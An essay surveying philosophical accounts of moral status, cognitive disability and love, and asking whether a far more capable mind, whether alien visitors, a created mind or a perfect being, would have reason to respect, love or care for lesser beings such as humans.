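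Vehmas and Curtis compare a great painting with a copy that matches it atom for atom. Most people would value the original more because of its relation to the artist. They also point out that a dead body no longer has a mind, yet we owe it respect because of the person it once was, even on a desert island where no one else would know how we treated it. So relations can give a thing value that everyone should recognise. But these examples show only that a thing can be valuable for its own sake in the way a rare stamp can. Because nobody can benefit a painting, Vehmas and Curtis add that an individual must have some consciousness and some capacity for well-being before a community can take her in.

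Vehmas and Curtis describe a "human community relation" that isn't purely biological. A child stands in this relation when human beings bear her, bring her up and treat her as one of them, even if she never votes, works or talks. Infants born without most of the brain, who are apparently never conscious, cannot stand in it. Vehmas and Curtis accept that these infants are worth less than most animals.

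Other relationships usually bind only the people in them, and Vehmas and Curtis accept that a mother's special duties to her son are hers alone. They say membership in the human community is different because all of us owe people with profound disabilities the care we owe everyone else. McMahan denies that we all owe them this. Vehmas and Curtis also admit that it is "very difficult to justify theoretically" why the worth we confer on human beings should have more weight than the worth we confer on pets.

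Vehmas and Curtis defend their view by arguing that a moral theory has to fit our firmest beliefs, and that McMahan reasons in the same way. He imagines Bright, who is exceptionally gifted, and Dull, who is slow and stolid. If worth rose with mental capacity, Bright would be worth more. McMahan finds this hard to accept, so he introduces a threshold above which everyone has equal worth, though he admits that it may look ad hoc. Vehmas and Curtis claim the same freedom to adjust their theory. This is a fair reply to McMahan, but it wouldn't persuade someone who didn't already share their belief.

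The bestowment view is also weakest where people most need its protection. Vehmas and Curtis mention the systematic mistreatment of disabled people in twentieth-century institutions. If being treated as human is part of what gives these people their worth, then an institution that never treated them as human might seem to have removed the worth that made its conduct wrong. Vehmas and Curtis could answer that a community includes more than the staff of one institution, but that answer fails if the rest of society doesn't treat them as human either.

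### Siding with human beings

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we could favour human beings without a theory of this sort. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he considers the charge that favouring humans is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. He replies that humans are more important to us, and that we need not claim they are more important to the universe, which has no point of view.

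He also thinks the comparison with racism is faulty. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at "he's black". They added false claims, for example about intelligence. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what their minds are like.

A critic could say that this only shows how deep the prejudice goes. Williams answers that people can demand a justification from one another. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people could question him too. Williams says that how we should treat animals is the only question about them, because they will never ask for our reasons or understand them.

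Some utilitarians appeal instead to an imaginary observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks a few seconds of this would be unendurable, and that anyone really guided by it would annihilate the planet if he could. He wants us to extend our sympathy to animals, but as part of human life. A utilitarian might reply that the observer is a device for comparing harms, and that nobody has to feel what it feels. Williams would still ask why its verdict should have authority over us.

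In his article *Humanism* (2018), Kieran Setiya defends the related view that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that this reason covers people born with severe cognitive disabilities. Stephen Mulhall, another philosopher in this tradition, holds that seeing someone as a human being already means seeing her as a fellow creature with a claim on us. On his view, if she can't join in the usual human activities, she has suffered a misfortune that could have happened to anyone, and her status is unaffected.

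The usual objection to humanism is that fellow feeling may explain why we favour human beings without justifying the preference. If fellow feeling were a reliable guide to what matters morally, we might expect to feel more of it for an intelligent and kind Martian than for a human infant who does not respond to anyone. Humanists also have to say who counts as a human being. Williams denies that a fertilised egg is one, and recalls Jonathan Glover's remark that a man who was promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs. The comparison is persuasive for an embryo, but less so for a conscious fetus a month or two before birth.

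### When the more capable mind is not human

McMahan imagined a morally sensitive Martian to separate two of these views. If people with radical cognitive limitation have their status because reason is normal for their kind, the Martian would have to respect it. If their status comes from the tie of birth between human beings, the Martian doesn't share that tie and so doesn't have that reason to respect their status.

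The appeal to a species norm therefore covers more individuals, but it helps us only if the norm is high enough. If a far greater mind required some capacity that humans normally lack, our whole species would fall below its standard, and even the brightest of us could not appeal to what is normal for humans. Kagan's suggestion might do slightly better if the greater mind could raise us to its own level, since we could then say that we might have been its equals, but the same would be true of any dog it could improve in that way.

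Kittay's argument is limited in a different way, because it works only where we already accept that the mother counts and can make demands of us, as we do among human beings. Every lamb on the shepherd's hill is also some mother's child, but he sells most of them and does not think that respect for the ewe requires him to keep her lamb. The argument would give another mind a reason to respect human children if that mind already respected human mothers, but not if it regarded them as we regard ewes.

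Vehmas and Curtis face a similar problem. They hold that when a community confers worth on someone, even outsiders must recognise it, so a visitor from another planet should value a disabled woman whose neighbours have accepted her as one of them. But sheep also accept one another into the flock, and we don't think this gives each sheep the status of a person. A community can confer worth only if it already matters morally, and a far more capable mind might doubt that ours does.

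Williams himself imagines superior visitors. If they came to eat us, he thinks we should defend ourselves and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. In his harder case, the visitors are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

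Some human beings would support the visitors on principle. Williams calls them collaborators, and calls those who rally to the slogan "Defend humanity" resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he thinks is an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. The collaborators would rely on principles that any rational being could share, but the visitors might conclude from those principles that this part of the universe will never improve until they have removed us. A collaborator who objected could not be sure that his objection was not another self-serving prejudice. Williams says that "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

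This gives human beings a reason to stand together, but not a reason for the visitors to stand with us. They too can say "it's one of us", which is presumably as good a reason for them as it is for us. Williams's argument does rule out the claim that their civilisation matters more to the universe than ours does. They would need some other reason to sweep us aside, though their preference for themselves might be enough.

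The visitors might still care about us as humane people care about animals, which are not members of the human group either. But Williams treats this sympathy as a human disposition, so he gives us no grounds for expecting it in other creatures. Much would also depend on whether we could argue with them. If we could, a visitor who thought the only question was how to treat us would be making the white man's mistake. If their reasons were completely beyond us, they would stand to us as we stand to animals, and the most we could hope for is for them to act as our trustees.

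### Making and raising a mind

A greater mind that has no relationship to us could perhaps create one by making or raising someone. One of Williams's visitors might, for example, adopt an orphaned human girl. Vehmas and Curtis think a parent's duties begin before the child has the capacities of a person, and that taking in a dog also creates duties. On their view, the visitor would owe the girl care however much less capable she was. By Kittay's reasoning, the other visitors would have to recognise the girl's worth too, because she would be the child of someone they respect. The rest of humanity would gain much less, just as a farmer's daughter who raises a lamb by hand may stop her father from selling it but not from selling the others.

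Making a creature seems to matter less than raising it. A shepherd who breeds a litter of puppies is responsible for them, because he caused them to need care. But farmers also breed lambs for slaughter, and most of them don't think that breeding a lamb obliges them to let it grow old. So a far more capable mind that had made us might have duties to us and still regard us as livestock.

The more capable mind could also be the child, if human beings made or raised a mind that came to surpass them. Parental duty would then be little help to us. Vehmas and Curtis describe it as essentially one-way, owed by parents to children even after the children have grown up. On that account, a child who far surpassed her parents would not owe them care merely because they were her parents. Many people think grown children owe their parents something, but they usually have in mind gratitude or affection,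 and both depend on what the parents were like.

Membership is more promising. Vehmas and Curtis doubt that any dog can fully join the human community, because of what dogs are like. A mind that could argue, work and keep promises would face fewer obstacles. If humans had raised it and treated it as one of their own, it might be a member in every way except birth, and it would then have a reason to be loyal to us that Williams's visitors lack. It might still not respond to that reason, just as some people raised in loving families leave home and never get in touch.

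## Love for someone who has less to admire

A visitor who adopted a human girl would owe her care. She would probably want the visitor to love her too, but it is harder to say what it could love her for. Its friends at home are cleverer than her and have better judgement, and they may also be kinder. If love is a response to someone's good qualities, the visitor has more reason to love its friends than to love her.

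If a man loves a woman for her good personality, he has just as much reason to love any other woman with a good personality, and he may have more reason to love one whose personality is better. Naar uses this example in *Subject-Relative Reasons for Love* to explain what philosophers call the problem of trading up. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong. A perfect duplicate of your sister would have every quality that might justify your love for your sister, but you would hardly have a reason to love the duplicate instead. Naar also raises the problem of lost properties. Love that ended when someone lost her looks or her wit would not seem genuine, so it is puzzling how those qualities could have justified it.

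In a human couple, either partner can have a reason to trade up. A husband may meet a woman who is wittier than his wife, and his wife may have a colleague who is more patient than he is. When two minds differ widely in capability, the less capable one nearly always loses the comparison. It may still be better in some respect, as an old dog may be more loyal than most of a shepherd's friends, but this isn't guaranteed.

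One reply is that the beloved's mixture of qualities may be too rare to find again. Bagley's example in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* is someone who is passionate about board games, has your favourite kind of wit and looks a bit like your celebrity crush. But rarity would make the girl irreplaceable only until the visitor met someone who fitted the description better, or until she changed.

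Bagley also questions whether such qualities are reasons for love at all. Thomas Hurka thinks they are, but admits he finds it puzzling that a woman's intelligence, which is a reason to admire her, should also be a reason to want her to be happy. Bagley thinks there is something fetishistic about wanting people to be happy just because they are clever or charming, as if that made them matter more. If he is right, the visitor has more reason to admire its friends than to admire the girl, but no more reason to love them. We then need another account of what, if anything, love responds to.

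### A value that forbids comparison

In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), Velleman models love on Kantian respect. For Kant, respect is an awareness of a person's worth that checks our selfish plans for using them. Velleman thinks love is an awareness of the same worth, but it checks our defences against being moved by the person. A farmer who avoids naming the lambs he is going to sell has roughly this kind of defence, because he is trying not to see them too clearly. When love disarms our defences, we really look at the other person, and sympathy or fascination may follow.

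The worth Velleman has in mind comes from a person's rational nature. He uses that term for the capacity to care about things reflectively, which includes the capacity to love, and not for intellect.

He uses Kant's claim that a person has a dignity rather than a price to explain why we don't replace someone we love with someone more admirable. We compare things that have a price because we must choose among them. But we should respond to a person's worth by valuing her for herself, without comparing her to others. So the visitor can believe that the girl and its friends have the same kind of worth and still refuse to compare her to them.

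Velleman uses this idea to solve a puzzle from childhood, when adults tell you that you are special and then that everyone is. Some adults explain that nobody else is quite like you. Velleman thinks this makes matters worse, because it treats you like the only applicant who fits a narrow job description. Anyone else who fit it could still replace you.

Velleman's account doesn't require lover and beloved to be equally clever. He quotes the refrain of Dr. Seuss's *Horton Hears a Who!*, in which an elephant protects people who live on a speck of dust: "A person's a person, no matter how small." He calls respect the required minimum response to a person's worth, and love the optional maximum. The visitor would therefore have to respect the girl, but it could love her, or love none of us, without making a mistake.

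One reason we love only a few people, Velleman says, is that we see someone's personhood only indirectly, through things like the way she walks or talks. Some people's manner reveals it to us better than others'. Love also takes attention that we might have given to someone else. Human beings soon run out of attention, but a far greater mind might have enough for everyone.

The girl's worth would not diminish if she lost her looks or her wit, so love for her would always be justified. The visitor's love might still end if the visitor stopped really looking at her. Velleman describes a husband who long ago stopped looking at his wife or listening to her, but who is still so attached to her that he would rush to rescue her. Velleman thinks this husband no longer loves her.

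He also denies that love includes a desire to help the beloved or be with them. People can dearly love a cranky grandfather whose company they can't stand. On his view, love leads us to help by making our sympathy responsive to another person's needs. But then a mind without sympathy could apparently love the girl and let her starve, so its care would matter much more than its love to anyone who depended on it.

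Love also would not give the visitor a reason to rescue the girl before a stranger. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife. Velleman agrees that the man should save her, but because of the life they share and the commitments they have made, not because he loves her.

### Babies, dogs and other people's children

Foster (2016), in *The Priority of the Good Over Right in Love*, objects that Velleman's account seems to leave out parents' love for their children, because children are not yet fully persons in Kant's sense. Dogs will never be persons in that sense. Velleman departs from Kant here and accepts that we love many things that have no rational nature. He says the essential point is that love responds to a value that cannot be compared. But if a baby or a dog has such a value, that value must come from something other than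 rational nature.

Korsgaard's account of animals seems a natural way to fill this gap. If the sheepdog is an end in herself because things matter to her, the shepherd may be seeing that when his defences fall. This weakens the link between love and Kantian respect, but it would allow a far more capable mind to love us even if it thought that what we do hardly counts as reasoning.

Some philosophers would hesitate to call this love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) suggests that love for a dog may be "a kind of deficient mode" of the love we usually reserve for persons. It says we can care about a dog for her own sake, but not in a way personal enough to be love. A far greater mind might say the same of its feelings for us. That might hurt our pride, but it would matter little if the mind wanted our good for our own sake.

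The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Foster quotes, raises another objection. He asks what we should say about a parent who happens to see rational nature expressed in his child's classmates but not in his own child. On Velleman's account, the parent could love the classmates instead and be right about everyone's worth. Similarly, the visitor might adopt the girl, find her manner hard to read, and love the boy next door.

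In *Loving a Narrator*, Lopez-Cantero (2024) revises Velleman's view to make love more personal. She argues that we love a person's "inner narrator", the capacity to make one's own actions intelligible to oneself, and that we perceive it through the person's actions and how they interpret them. This gives the visitor more reason to attend to the girl in particular, but it makes love for a dog even harder to explain.

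### Loving what is particular about someone

Lord (2026), in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, agrees that every person is lovable but gives more weight to what makes each one different. He imagines a couple, Italo and Ifrah. If Italo's love is justified only by the fact that Ifrah is a person, he has the same justification for loving her romantic rival, or Charles Manson. Ifrah could reasonably be annoyed by that. But particular qualities do not last. Italo grows old and becomes secretive, irritable and reckless. Lord thinks it would be monstrous to say that Ifrah is no longer permitted to love him.

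Lord's solution is to treat dignity like a colour. Just as every red thing is a particular shade of red, everyone with dignity has it in a particular way, which may include a sharp wit, integrity, or even a way of walking. These details are reasons to love the person. When Italo changes, he has dignity in a different way, so there are different reasons to love him. Lord compares this with the grace of a painting. A Holbein portrait and a Renoir garden scene can both be graceful, but someone who loves the Holbein need not love the Renoir, even if the Renoir is more graceful.

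On this view, the girl has her own wit and her own way of seeing things, so she is more than someone who has less of what the visitor's brilliant friends have. Lord connects dignity with having a perspective on the world, which depends on capacities for agency that vary among creatures. He says human perspectives are particularly broad, but he treats being lovable as all or nothing, so a narrower perspective need not make anyone less lovable. A dog might be lovable in this way too if her way of acting on what she sees and wants gives her a perspective, although Lord is mainly concerned with persons.

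The comparison with paintings does not solve the whole problem, because Lord admits that a rival, Becca, could have the same kind of wit as Ifrah and more of it. He adds that relationships strengthen the reasons for love. The last day of an exhibition makes any reasons to go more pressing, though it is not itself a reason, since the exhibition may be terrible. In the same way, Italo's life with Ifrah strengthens his reasons to love her so much that he is required to. The requirement is to care about her, since Lord doesn't think anyone can be required to perceive another's worth. Italo's care counts as love because it began with perceiving Ifrah's worth.

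On this view, the visitor may love any human being it gets to know, and years of raising the girl could make it wrong to stop caring about her. Knowing that someone is a person is enough to respect her, but Lord says that loving her fittingly requires being acquainted with what she in particular is like.

Lord also separates love from care. He thinks it is always fitting to appreciate a person's worth, but that the mother of a very vicious man may have to appreciate his from afar. A greater mind that respected us could therefore appreciate us much as we appreciate a Holbein painting, and do nothing more. On Lord's account, this would not be a fault unless the mind had a relationship with us.

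### The relationship as the reason

In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Kolodny argues that our reason for loving someone is our relationship to her. If you ask a mother why she loves this girl rather than another, "because she is my daughter" is a complete answer. It holds even if her daughter is still a baby, and it gives her no reason to prefer somebody else's cleverer child. Bagley finds this a convincing account of loving attachment and points out that it covers attachments to animals. On this account, "she is mine" is also a good answer for the shepherd to give his neighbour.

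Kolodny asks you to imagine waking up to find that your child or closest friend means nothing to you, though neither of you has changed and you remember everything. He thinks you would be right to be alarmed, because your feelings would have stopped responding to a reason that was still there. The visitor's history with the girl would also remain, so the visitor would still have a reason to love her unless the relationship turned bad. This gives her more security than she would have if the visitor's love were always optional.

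But perhaps the visitor really values the relationship, and the girl is just the other party to it. The blog post *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007) quotes Kolodny's definition of love as a "final valuation of a relationship" and a non-final valuation of the person. Naar thinks this misplaces the focus, as if a lover said, "I appreciate you because you make a worthwhile relationship possible." He adds that the lover might then have reason to leave for someone who made a better relationship possible. The visitor could surely have a richer friendship with one of its own kind, so the trading-up problem would return.

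Kolodny can reply that the relationship explains why the person matters to the lover without making her a means to it, much as cooking explains why people want an enamelled frying pan for itself. And a better fifteen years could not replace the fifteen spent bringing up this girl, just as another famous pen could not replace Lincoln's. This is a good reply to the worry about better relationships, but a weaker one to Naar's other example, in which your wife changes places with a duplicate who has lived an identical life with a duplicate of you. Most people would still want their own wife back, but Naar asks why the actual history should make this difference, and it isn't enough to insist that it does.

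Bagley objects instead that we want friends and lovers to value us partly for what we are like. Nobody minds that parents go to a school recital for their child rather than for the music, but we would feel patronised if friends or lovers listened to everything we said in that way. The visitor might only ever be able to enjoy the girl's conversation as parents enjoy a recital. That would be a real loss to her as she grew up, though the visitor could still want her to be happy.

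Kolodny's account is weakest on strangers. Lord points out that on this view an orphan who lived as a hermit would be unlovable, whatever his merits. The other visitors, who have never had anything to do with human beings, would have no reason to love any of us. The account also leaves unclear how love could begin. Naar says the history that justifies love includes mutual concern, so the earliest concern must have some other basis. This second difficulty seems manageable, because pity, duty or usefulness can start a relationship.

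In the dissertation *Love first*, White (2019) suggests that our love for friends and family is under "outward pressure" to extend to strangers, because in loving a few people we find reason to love everyone. Velleman similarly says that when he sympathises with his wife over her difficulties at work, he finds himself sympathising with her colleagues too.

If White is right, a visitor who loved one human girl would have a reason to love the rest of us, but this depends on why it loves her. If it loves her for something it sees in her that all humans share, it would be inconsistent to see no reason to love the others. If its only reason is that she is its daughter, that reason does not apply to her classmates, just as the shepherd's love for his dog has not led him to love his sheep.

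### Love without reasons

Harry Frankfurt avoids the trading-up problem by denying that we love people for reasons. He argues that any quality that gave him a reason to love his children would give him an equal reason to love other children who had it. He describes love as a disinterested concern for the beloved's good, which depends less on feelings or opinions than on a stable structure of motives. In a passage Bagley quotes, he says that someone eager to help the sick will be content with any sick person, whereas a lover cannot accept a substitute.

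On this view, the visitor never loved the girl for her qualities, so comparing her with someone more admirable cannot count against her. Her value to the visitor "derives from and depends upon" its love, as Frankfurt says of anyone's beloved. Any mind with the right motives could love her, even if there was nothing in her to admire. But no mind would have a reason to, and a visitor who felt nothing for her would not be missing anything. Only stable motives would keep the visitor's love from lapsing. If it became indifferent to her, Frankfurt could call this unfortunate but not irrational.

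Bagley reports an objection from Troy Jollimore, who imagines a man with this sort of concern for a 1959 Mickey Mantle baseball card. If the man worships Mantle, he thinks he has a reason to love the card, though a poor one. If he sees no reason, Bagley says, his concern looks more like a compulsive tic than love. Lord adds that if nothing can justify love, nobody is lovable, however good they are.

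Defenders of Frankfurt's view point out that love often outlasts our good opinion of the person. Fear tends to go away when we learn there is no danger, but people go on loving someone they know to be awful. Naar answers that love is a long-term condition, like anger someone has felt towards his father for ten years. Such attitudes take time to fade, even after we decide they are unjustified.

Jollimore's baseball card example is a little unfair, because Frankfurt thinks of love as concern for the beloved's flourishing, and nothing can be good or bad for a baseball card. A fairer example would be a man devoted, for no reason he could give, to the welfare of one particular wasp. His devotion would seem odd to us, but the wasp would still benefit from it. A creature that needed looking after might not mind that such devotion was arbitrary, but it would have good reason to worry about whether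 it would last.

Kyla Ebels-Duggan, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that love consisting only of concern for someone's good makes the beloved too passive. The lover works out what is good for the beloved and tries to bring it about, even if this thwarts the beloved's own efforts. Two human beings can at least argue about what is good for one of them, but the girl might never win an argument with the visitor.

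### Bestowal and agape

The philosopher Irving Singer distinguished appraisal, which is finding valuable qualities in someone, from bestowal, which is giving her a special value by loving her. Foster explains that appraisal is central to Plato's eros, the desire that beauty arouses, and bestowal to agape, the Christian ideal of love. The theologian Anders Nygren called God's love for human beings "spontaneous and unmotivated". In Nygren's view, this love creates worth in them rather than responding to any worth they already have. Foster sees Frankfurt's account as a modern, non-religious form of agape.

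Bestowal in this sense differs from the worth that Vehmas and Curtis think a community confers, because nobody else has to recognise it. If the visitor bestows value on the girl, she becomes precious to it, though its friends may still find her ordinary. The visitor also doesn't have to deceive itself. Foster points out that we may know our children are objectively no more valuable than anyone else's, yet they are still more valuable in our eyes. So a far greater mind could measure the girl's abilities exactly and still treasure her.

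Agape does not depend on merit, so the girl could not earn it, nor could she lose it by growing old or dull. It would depend on the visitor's own nature, so she would be safe as long as the visitor remained loving but would have no protection if that changed.

If the visitor bestows its love on this girl and not on another, nothing about either of them explains the choice. If it loves everyone alike, it makes no arbitrary choice, but the individual seems not to matter. Neera Badhwar, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry, describes agape as independent of what the loved person is fundamentally like as an individual. A visitor who loved the girl in this way would be rather like Frankfurt's helper of the sick. It would not leave her for someone better, but it might not mind if someone exchanged her for another child.

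Ordinary parents would mind having their child replaced by another. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* discusses parents who would not swap their daughter Ada for another child, Eva, but who might still part with Ada, heartbroken, if they believed she would flourish more in a different family. The example usefully distinguishes refusing to exchange someone from refusing to let her go. A collector might refuse both, but a parent who cares about Ada's good could refuse every exchange and still give her up.

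Irving Singer thinks love needs appraisal as well as bestowal, because something about a person has to draw the lover to her. This need not bring back the trading-up problem, since the lover only has to find something to like in her, not the best person available. The dog's patience may have won the shepherd over without his comparing it with other dogs. The visitor could likewise warm to the girl because she laughed at its jokes, even if its friends understood them better.

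In *Love First*, White (2025) defends love for all. He argues that love is the right response to other people's humanity, which explains the choice of whom to love. Nygren's agape, by contrast, does not respond to anything in the person. White answers the objection that nobody can love billions of individuals by arguing that love can have a general object, so we can love human beings in general as well as particular people. Lord applies White's idea to respect, using the example of Jack, who respects the Millers. When a new Miller is born, Jack's respect may extend to the baby before he knows anything about it.

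General love would let a far greater mind love people it had never met. Lord allows love for people one has never met only if it is general, and Kolodny's account does not allow it. Lord reads White as saying that beings with human limitations have decisive reason not to love everyone in this way. If those are limits on time and attention, a much greater mind might not have them.

But someone can love human beings in general as a butterfly collector loves a species, and not be troubled when one dies so long as plenty are left. The girl would be safe only if the visitor's love of human beings included wanting what is good for each of them, even those it will never meet.

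## Whether the gap can be too wide

The visitor and the girl can at least talk to each other. The gap between gods and humans is much wider, and philosophers and theologians have long asked whether a god could be friends with a human, and whether a perfect being would have any reason to care what happens to us. Their arguments concern what such a being would be like, so we can follow them without deciding whether any god exists.

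### Friendship with a god

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that unequal people can be friends, such as father and son or ruler and subject. Neither friend gets back the same thing he gives, and neither should expect to. The better or more useful of the two should receive more love than he gives, and Aristotle thinks this makes them equals of a kind.

Aristotle thinks unequal people can be friends only up to a point. If they differ enormously in virtue, wealth or anything else, they are not friends and do not even expect to be. He mentions kings and their humblest subjects, but he thinks the gods are the clearest case, because they surpass us in every good thing. He admits that nobody can say exactly where friendship becomes impossible. It can survive the loss of a great deal, but he thinks a god is too far above us to be our friend.

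Aristotle explains this by saying that equality in justice mainly means giving in proportion to merit, while in friendship it mainly means giving equal amounts, and proportion comes second. Extra love from the lesser friend can make up for a modest difference, but presumably not for the difference between us and a god. Flannery, in *Can an Aristotelian Consider Himself a Friend of God?*, quotes a further reason from the *Magna Moralia*, which he takes to be a student's record of Aristotle's thought: friendship requires an exchange of affection, and it would be strange for anyone to say that he loved Zeus.

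Neither reason rules out care. Aristotle says that a good king looks after his subjects for the sake of their well-being, as a shepherd looks after his sheep. Flannery points out that Aristotle calls this relation a kind of friendship but denies that the two parties are friends. Care doesn't have to be returned, so a god could care about people who could never be its friends.

A greater mind can usually understand what a lesser one needs better than the lesser one can understand it. A shepherd knows why his dog's hip hurts and what will help, although the dog understands very little about his troubles. A wide gap might still prevent care if the greater mind could not tell what was good for the lesser one.

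A god might also have no interest in us. Aristotle argues that God needs nothing and so needs no friend. In the *Metaphysics* he describes God's thinking as thinking about thinking, and some readers conclude that such a God takes no notice of human beings. Flannery disagrees, citing a passage in which Aristotle says that the gods seem to care about human affairs and would reasonably favour those who most love the intellect, since it is what most resembles them. If the gods favour people for that reason, someone who reasoned very little could not expect much favour. But a being that needed nothing from us could not be keeping us for our usefulness, so any care it showed would be easier to trust than the shepherd's.

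### Wishing someone to become a god

Aristotle also asks whether we should wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods. If they became gods, we would lose them as friends, and friends are good to have. He answers that if we wish a friend well for his own sake, the friend must remain "the sort of being he is". We should therefore wish him the greatest goods that a human being can have. Aristotle adds that perhaps we should not wish him all of these, since each of us wishes good to himself most of all.

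Part of this answer seems selfish. A man who wanted his friend to stay human only to keep his company would not be thinking of the friend's good. But Aristotle's remark also suggests a better reason, which is that a benefit has to go to the person we wanted to benefit. If becoming a god would destroy the friend and leave a god in his place, the friend would gain nothing from it.

Suppose the shepherd could give his dog Kagan's vitamin, which would turn her into a creature that could write poetry. If she still remembered the hill and liked to sleep by the stove, we might say she had gained a great deal. If nothing of her old life remained, the shepherd would in effect have swapped her for a stranger. It would also matter whether he wanted her to have a richer life or was bored and wanted someone to talk to.

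Parents help a baby become an adult, which is also an enormous change, and nobody thinks this shows that they never loved the baby. But babies normally develop in this way, and a child who could not would miss much of what is good for her, whereas a dog misses nothing by not becoming a poet. So a greater mind can care for a lesser one and help it grow, but if the greater mind wants to turn it into another kind of being, it needs some reason to think the change is good for the creature that exists now. It could also ask human beings whether they want the change. If we refused and it went ahead because it preferred what we would become, it would be hard to describe this as caring for us as we are.

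The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas considered the objection that we cannot be friends with God because God is infinitely distant from us. Flannery notes that Aquinas could have appealed to Aristotle's account of unequal friendships. Instead, he replied that grace makes people God and sons of God, and that they have this love for God as such rather than as human beings. A Christian can say that raising the lesser party in this way is care for what we are, because God made us for this union and we are incomplete without it. To someone without that belief about our purpose, the same change could look like replacing us with something else.

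### Reasons that permit but do not require

The philosopher of religion Mark Murphy argues in *God's Own Ethics* (2017) that an absolutely perfect being could care about us but would not have to. He is responding to the argument from evil, according to which pointless suffering is evidence against God because a perfect God would prevent it. Murphy replies that a perfect being need not prevent it.

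Murphy relies on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act, other things equal. If your hand is on a hot stove, the pain is a requiring reason to move it. A justifying reason makes it rational to act, but you can rationally decline. For example, a stranger's need for a kidney could make it rational to give him one of yours, despite the pain and risk, without making it irrational to keep it. Murphy thinks that our welfare gives a perfect being only justifying reasons to promote it.

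Murphy, in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, begins from the gap between something's being bad for one person and someone else's having a reason to prevent it. He considers four ways to close the gap:

- Followers of Thomas Hobbes say that we are vulnerable to one another and need to cooperate.
- Followers of Hume say that we naturally sympathise with others.
- Followers of Aristotle say that concern for others belongs to living well as the kind of being we are.
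- Followers of Kant say that each of us is one person among others who are equally real, so we cannot consistently care only about our own pain.

Murphy argues that the facts that give humans reason to look after one another do not give a perfect being a requiring reason to look after us. It does not need our cooperation, for instance, and it is not a member of our kind. He sees nothing odd in this, because a fact can be a reason for one agent and not for another. He still thinks every human being should care about every other's suffering.

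This shows at most that we lack an argument that a perfect being has requiring reasons. According to Duncan's review of Murphy's *God's Own Ethics*, Murphy also argues that a perfect being would not have them. A perfect being is perfectly sovereign, and it is more sovereign if more is left to its choice. So when more than one account of its duties is reasonable, we should prefer the one that leaves it freest. Murphy also holds that creatures are good only by sharing in God's goodness. Making us happier would then change how that goodness appears in the world but would not add to it.

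The one firm limit Murphy sets is that a perfect being never intends evil to its creatures, because an action aimed at evil succeeds only if the evil happens, and acting that way would make the being worse. But it may foresee suffering and allow it. Wilson, in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, discusses Erik Wielenberg's example of a perfect being that creates a few people who live short, agonising lives as a means to a beautiful visual display and a symphony. Murphy accepts that this may be possible, though he says those people would owe the being no allegiance.

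A perfect being can also bind itself, for example by promising that everyone who follows its will can have a life that is good on the whole. Murphy thinks any such promise should astonish us, because we are trivial from that being's point of view and its favour would be "an unmerited generosity".

Murphy goes further in a later book, *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021). As Rutledge and Wessling (2023) report in *God of Holy Love*, he claims that God's holiness gives God requiring reasons to keep his distance from limited beings. These reasons are stronger the more limited the creature is and the more intimate the relationship would be. God's reasons of love still only justify acting on them, without requiring it. On this view, when God does come close to us, he has a reason of love to do so but also a reason of holiness not to.

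### Would indifference be a flaw?

Duncan imagines finding a button that would rid the world of malaria without any sacrifice. He doesn't press it, explaining that he doesn't want to think about malaria even for a moment. He seems to be failing to respond to a very strong reason to press it. The kidney example sounded plausible partly because giving up a kidney is a sacrifice, but an all-powerful being would sacrifice nothing by helping us.

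Jordan, in *The Divine Ethic and the Argument from Evil*, uses a similar case. A woman sees on a surveillance camera that a high fence has trapped a deer in the path of a forest fire. She could flip a switch to open a gate, but for no reason she doesn't. Jordan asks us to assume that she has no moral duty to deer. We would still think she lacked something important, which he identifies as mercy.

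Murphy could answer that Jones is a human being and we are judging her by human standards. Jordan also argues, without relying on mercy, that a perfectly rational being chooses the better of two outcomes when nothing counts against doing so, and that a world without pointless suffering is better than one with it. Murphy replies that suffering is bad because of what it does to those who suffer, so we have reason to care about it only if we have reason to care about them. Whether a perfect being must care about them is the question in dispute. This reply is fair, but it commits Murphy to the view that a perfect being who knows exactly how much the deer is suffering, and could stop it without effort, makes no mistake by ignoring it. Many people will find that harder to believe than any of his premises.

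Duncan also doubts that Murphy can consistently hold that a perfect being must not aim at our harm but may be indifferent to it. He asks why a duty to promote the good of creatures would limit the being's sovereignty if respect for their good does not. Murphy says that the being's own goodness, not ours, rules out intending evil. Duncan finds this distinction too slight, and he thinks indifference to evil fits badly with holiness.

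Wilson accepts that a perfect being might have only justifying reasons to help us, which would permit it to ignore us, but argues that it would help anyway. Murphy believes that such a being is perfectly free, meaning that its only desires come from recognising reasons. If it sees that helping us would be good, and has no better reason to do something else, it has no desire that would stop it from helping. Wilson allows that other reasons, such as reasons of beauty or holiness, might sometimes outweigh our welfare.

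Draper (2017), in *Evil and the God of Abraham, Anselm, and Murphy*, objects to Murphy's use of probabilities. Murphy treats the chance of so much suffering if God exists as though it were the chance if God exists and has only justifying reasons. But we can't be sure that God would have only justifying reasons. Someone who thought Murphy's hypothesis was as likely as not would have to give equal weight to the possibility that a perfect being must help. Draper adds that Murphy's views make human immorality harder for Christians to explain.

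Rutledge and Wessling grant that the gap in value between God and creatures is overwhelming, and even that holiness gives God some reason to keep away from them. They deny that the gap settles whether God must care. Parents have a requiring reason to feed their own child that strangers don't have, so whether a reason is requiring can depend on who has it. A being that is loving by nature might likewise have requiring reasons to love whatever is worth loving. They also argue that the best love is not comparative. A man who loved his children mainly because they were more gifted than other children would love them badly. If God's love is not comparative either, it does not matter how far we fall short of God.

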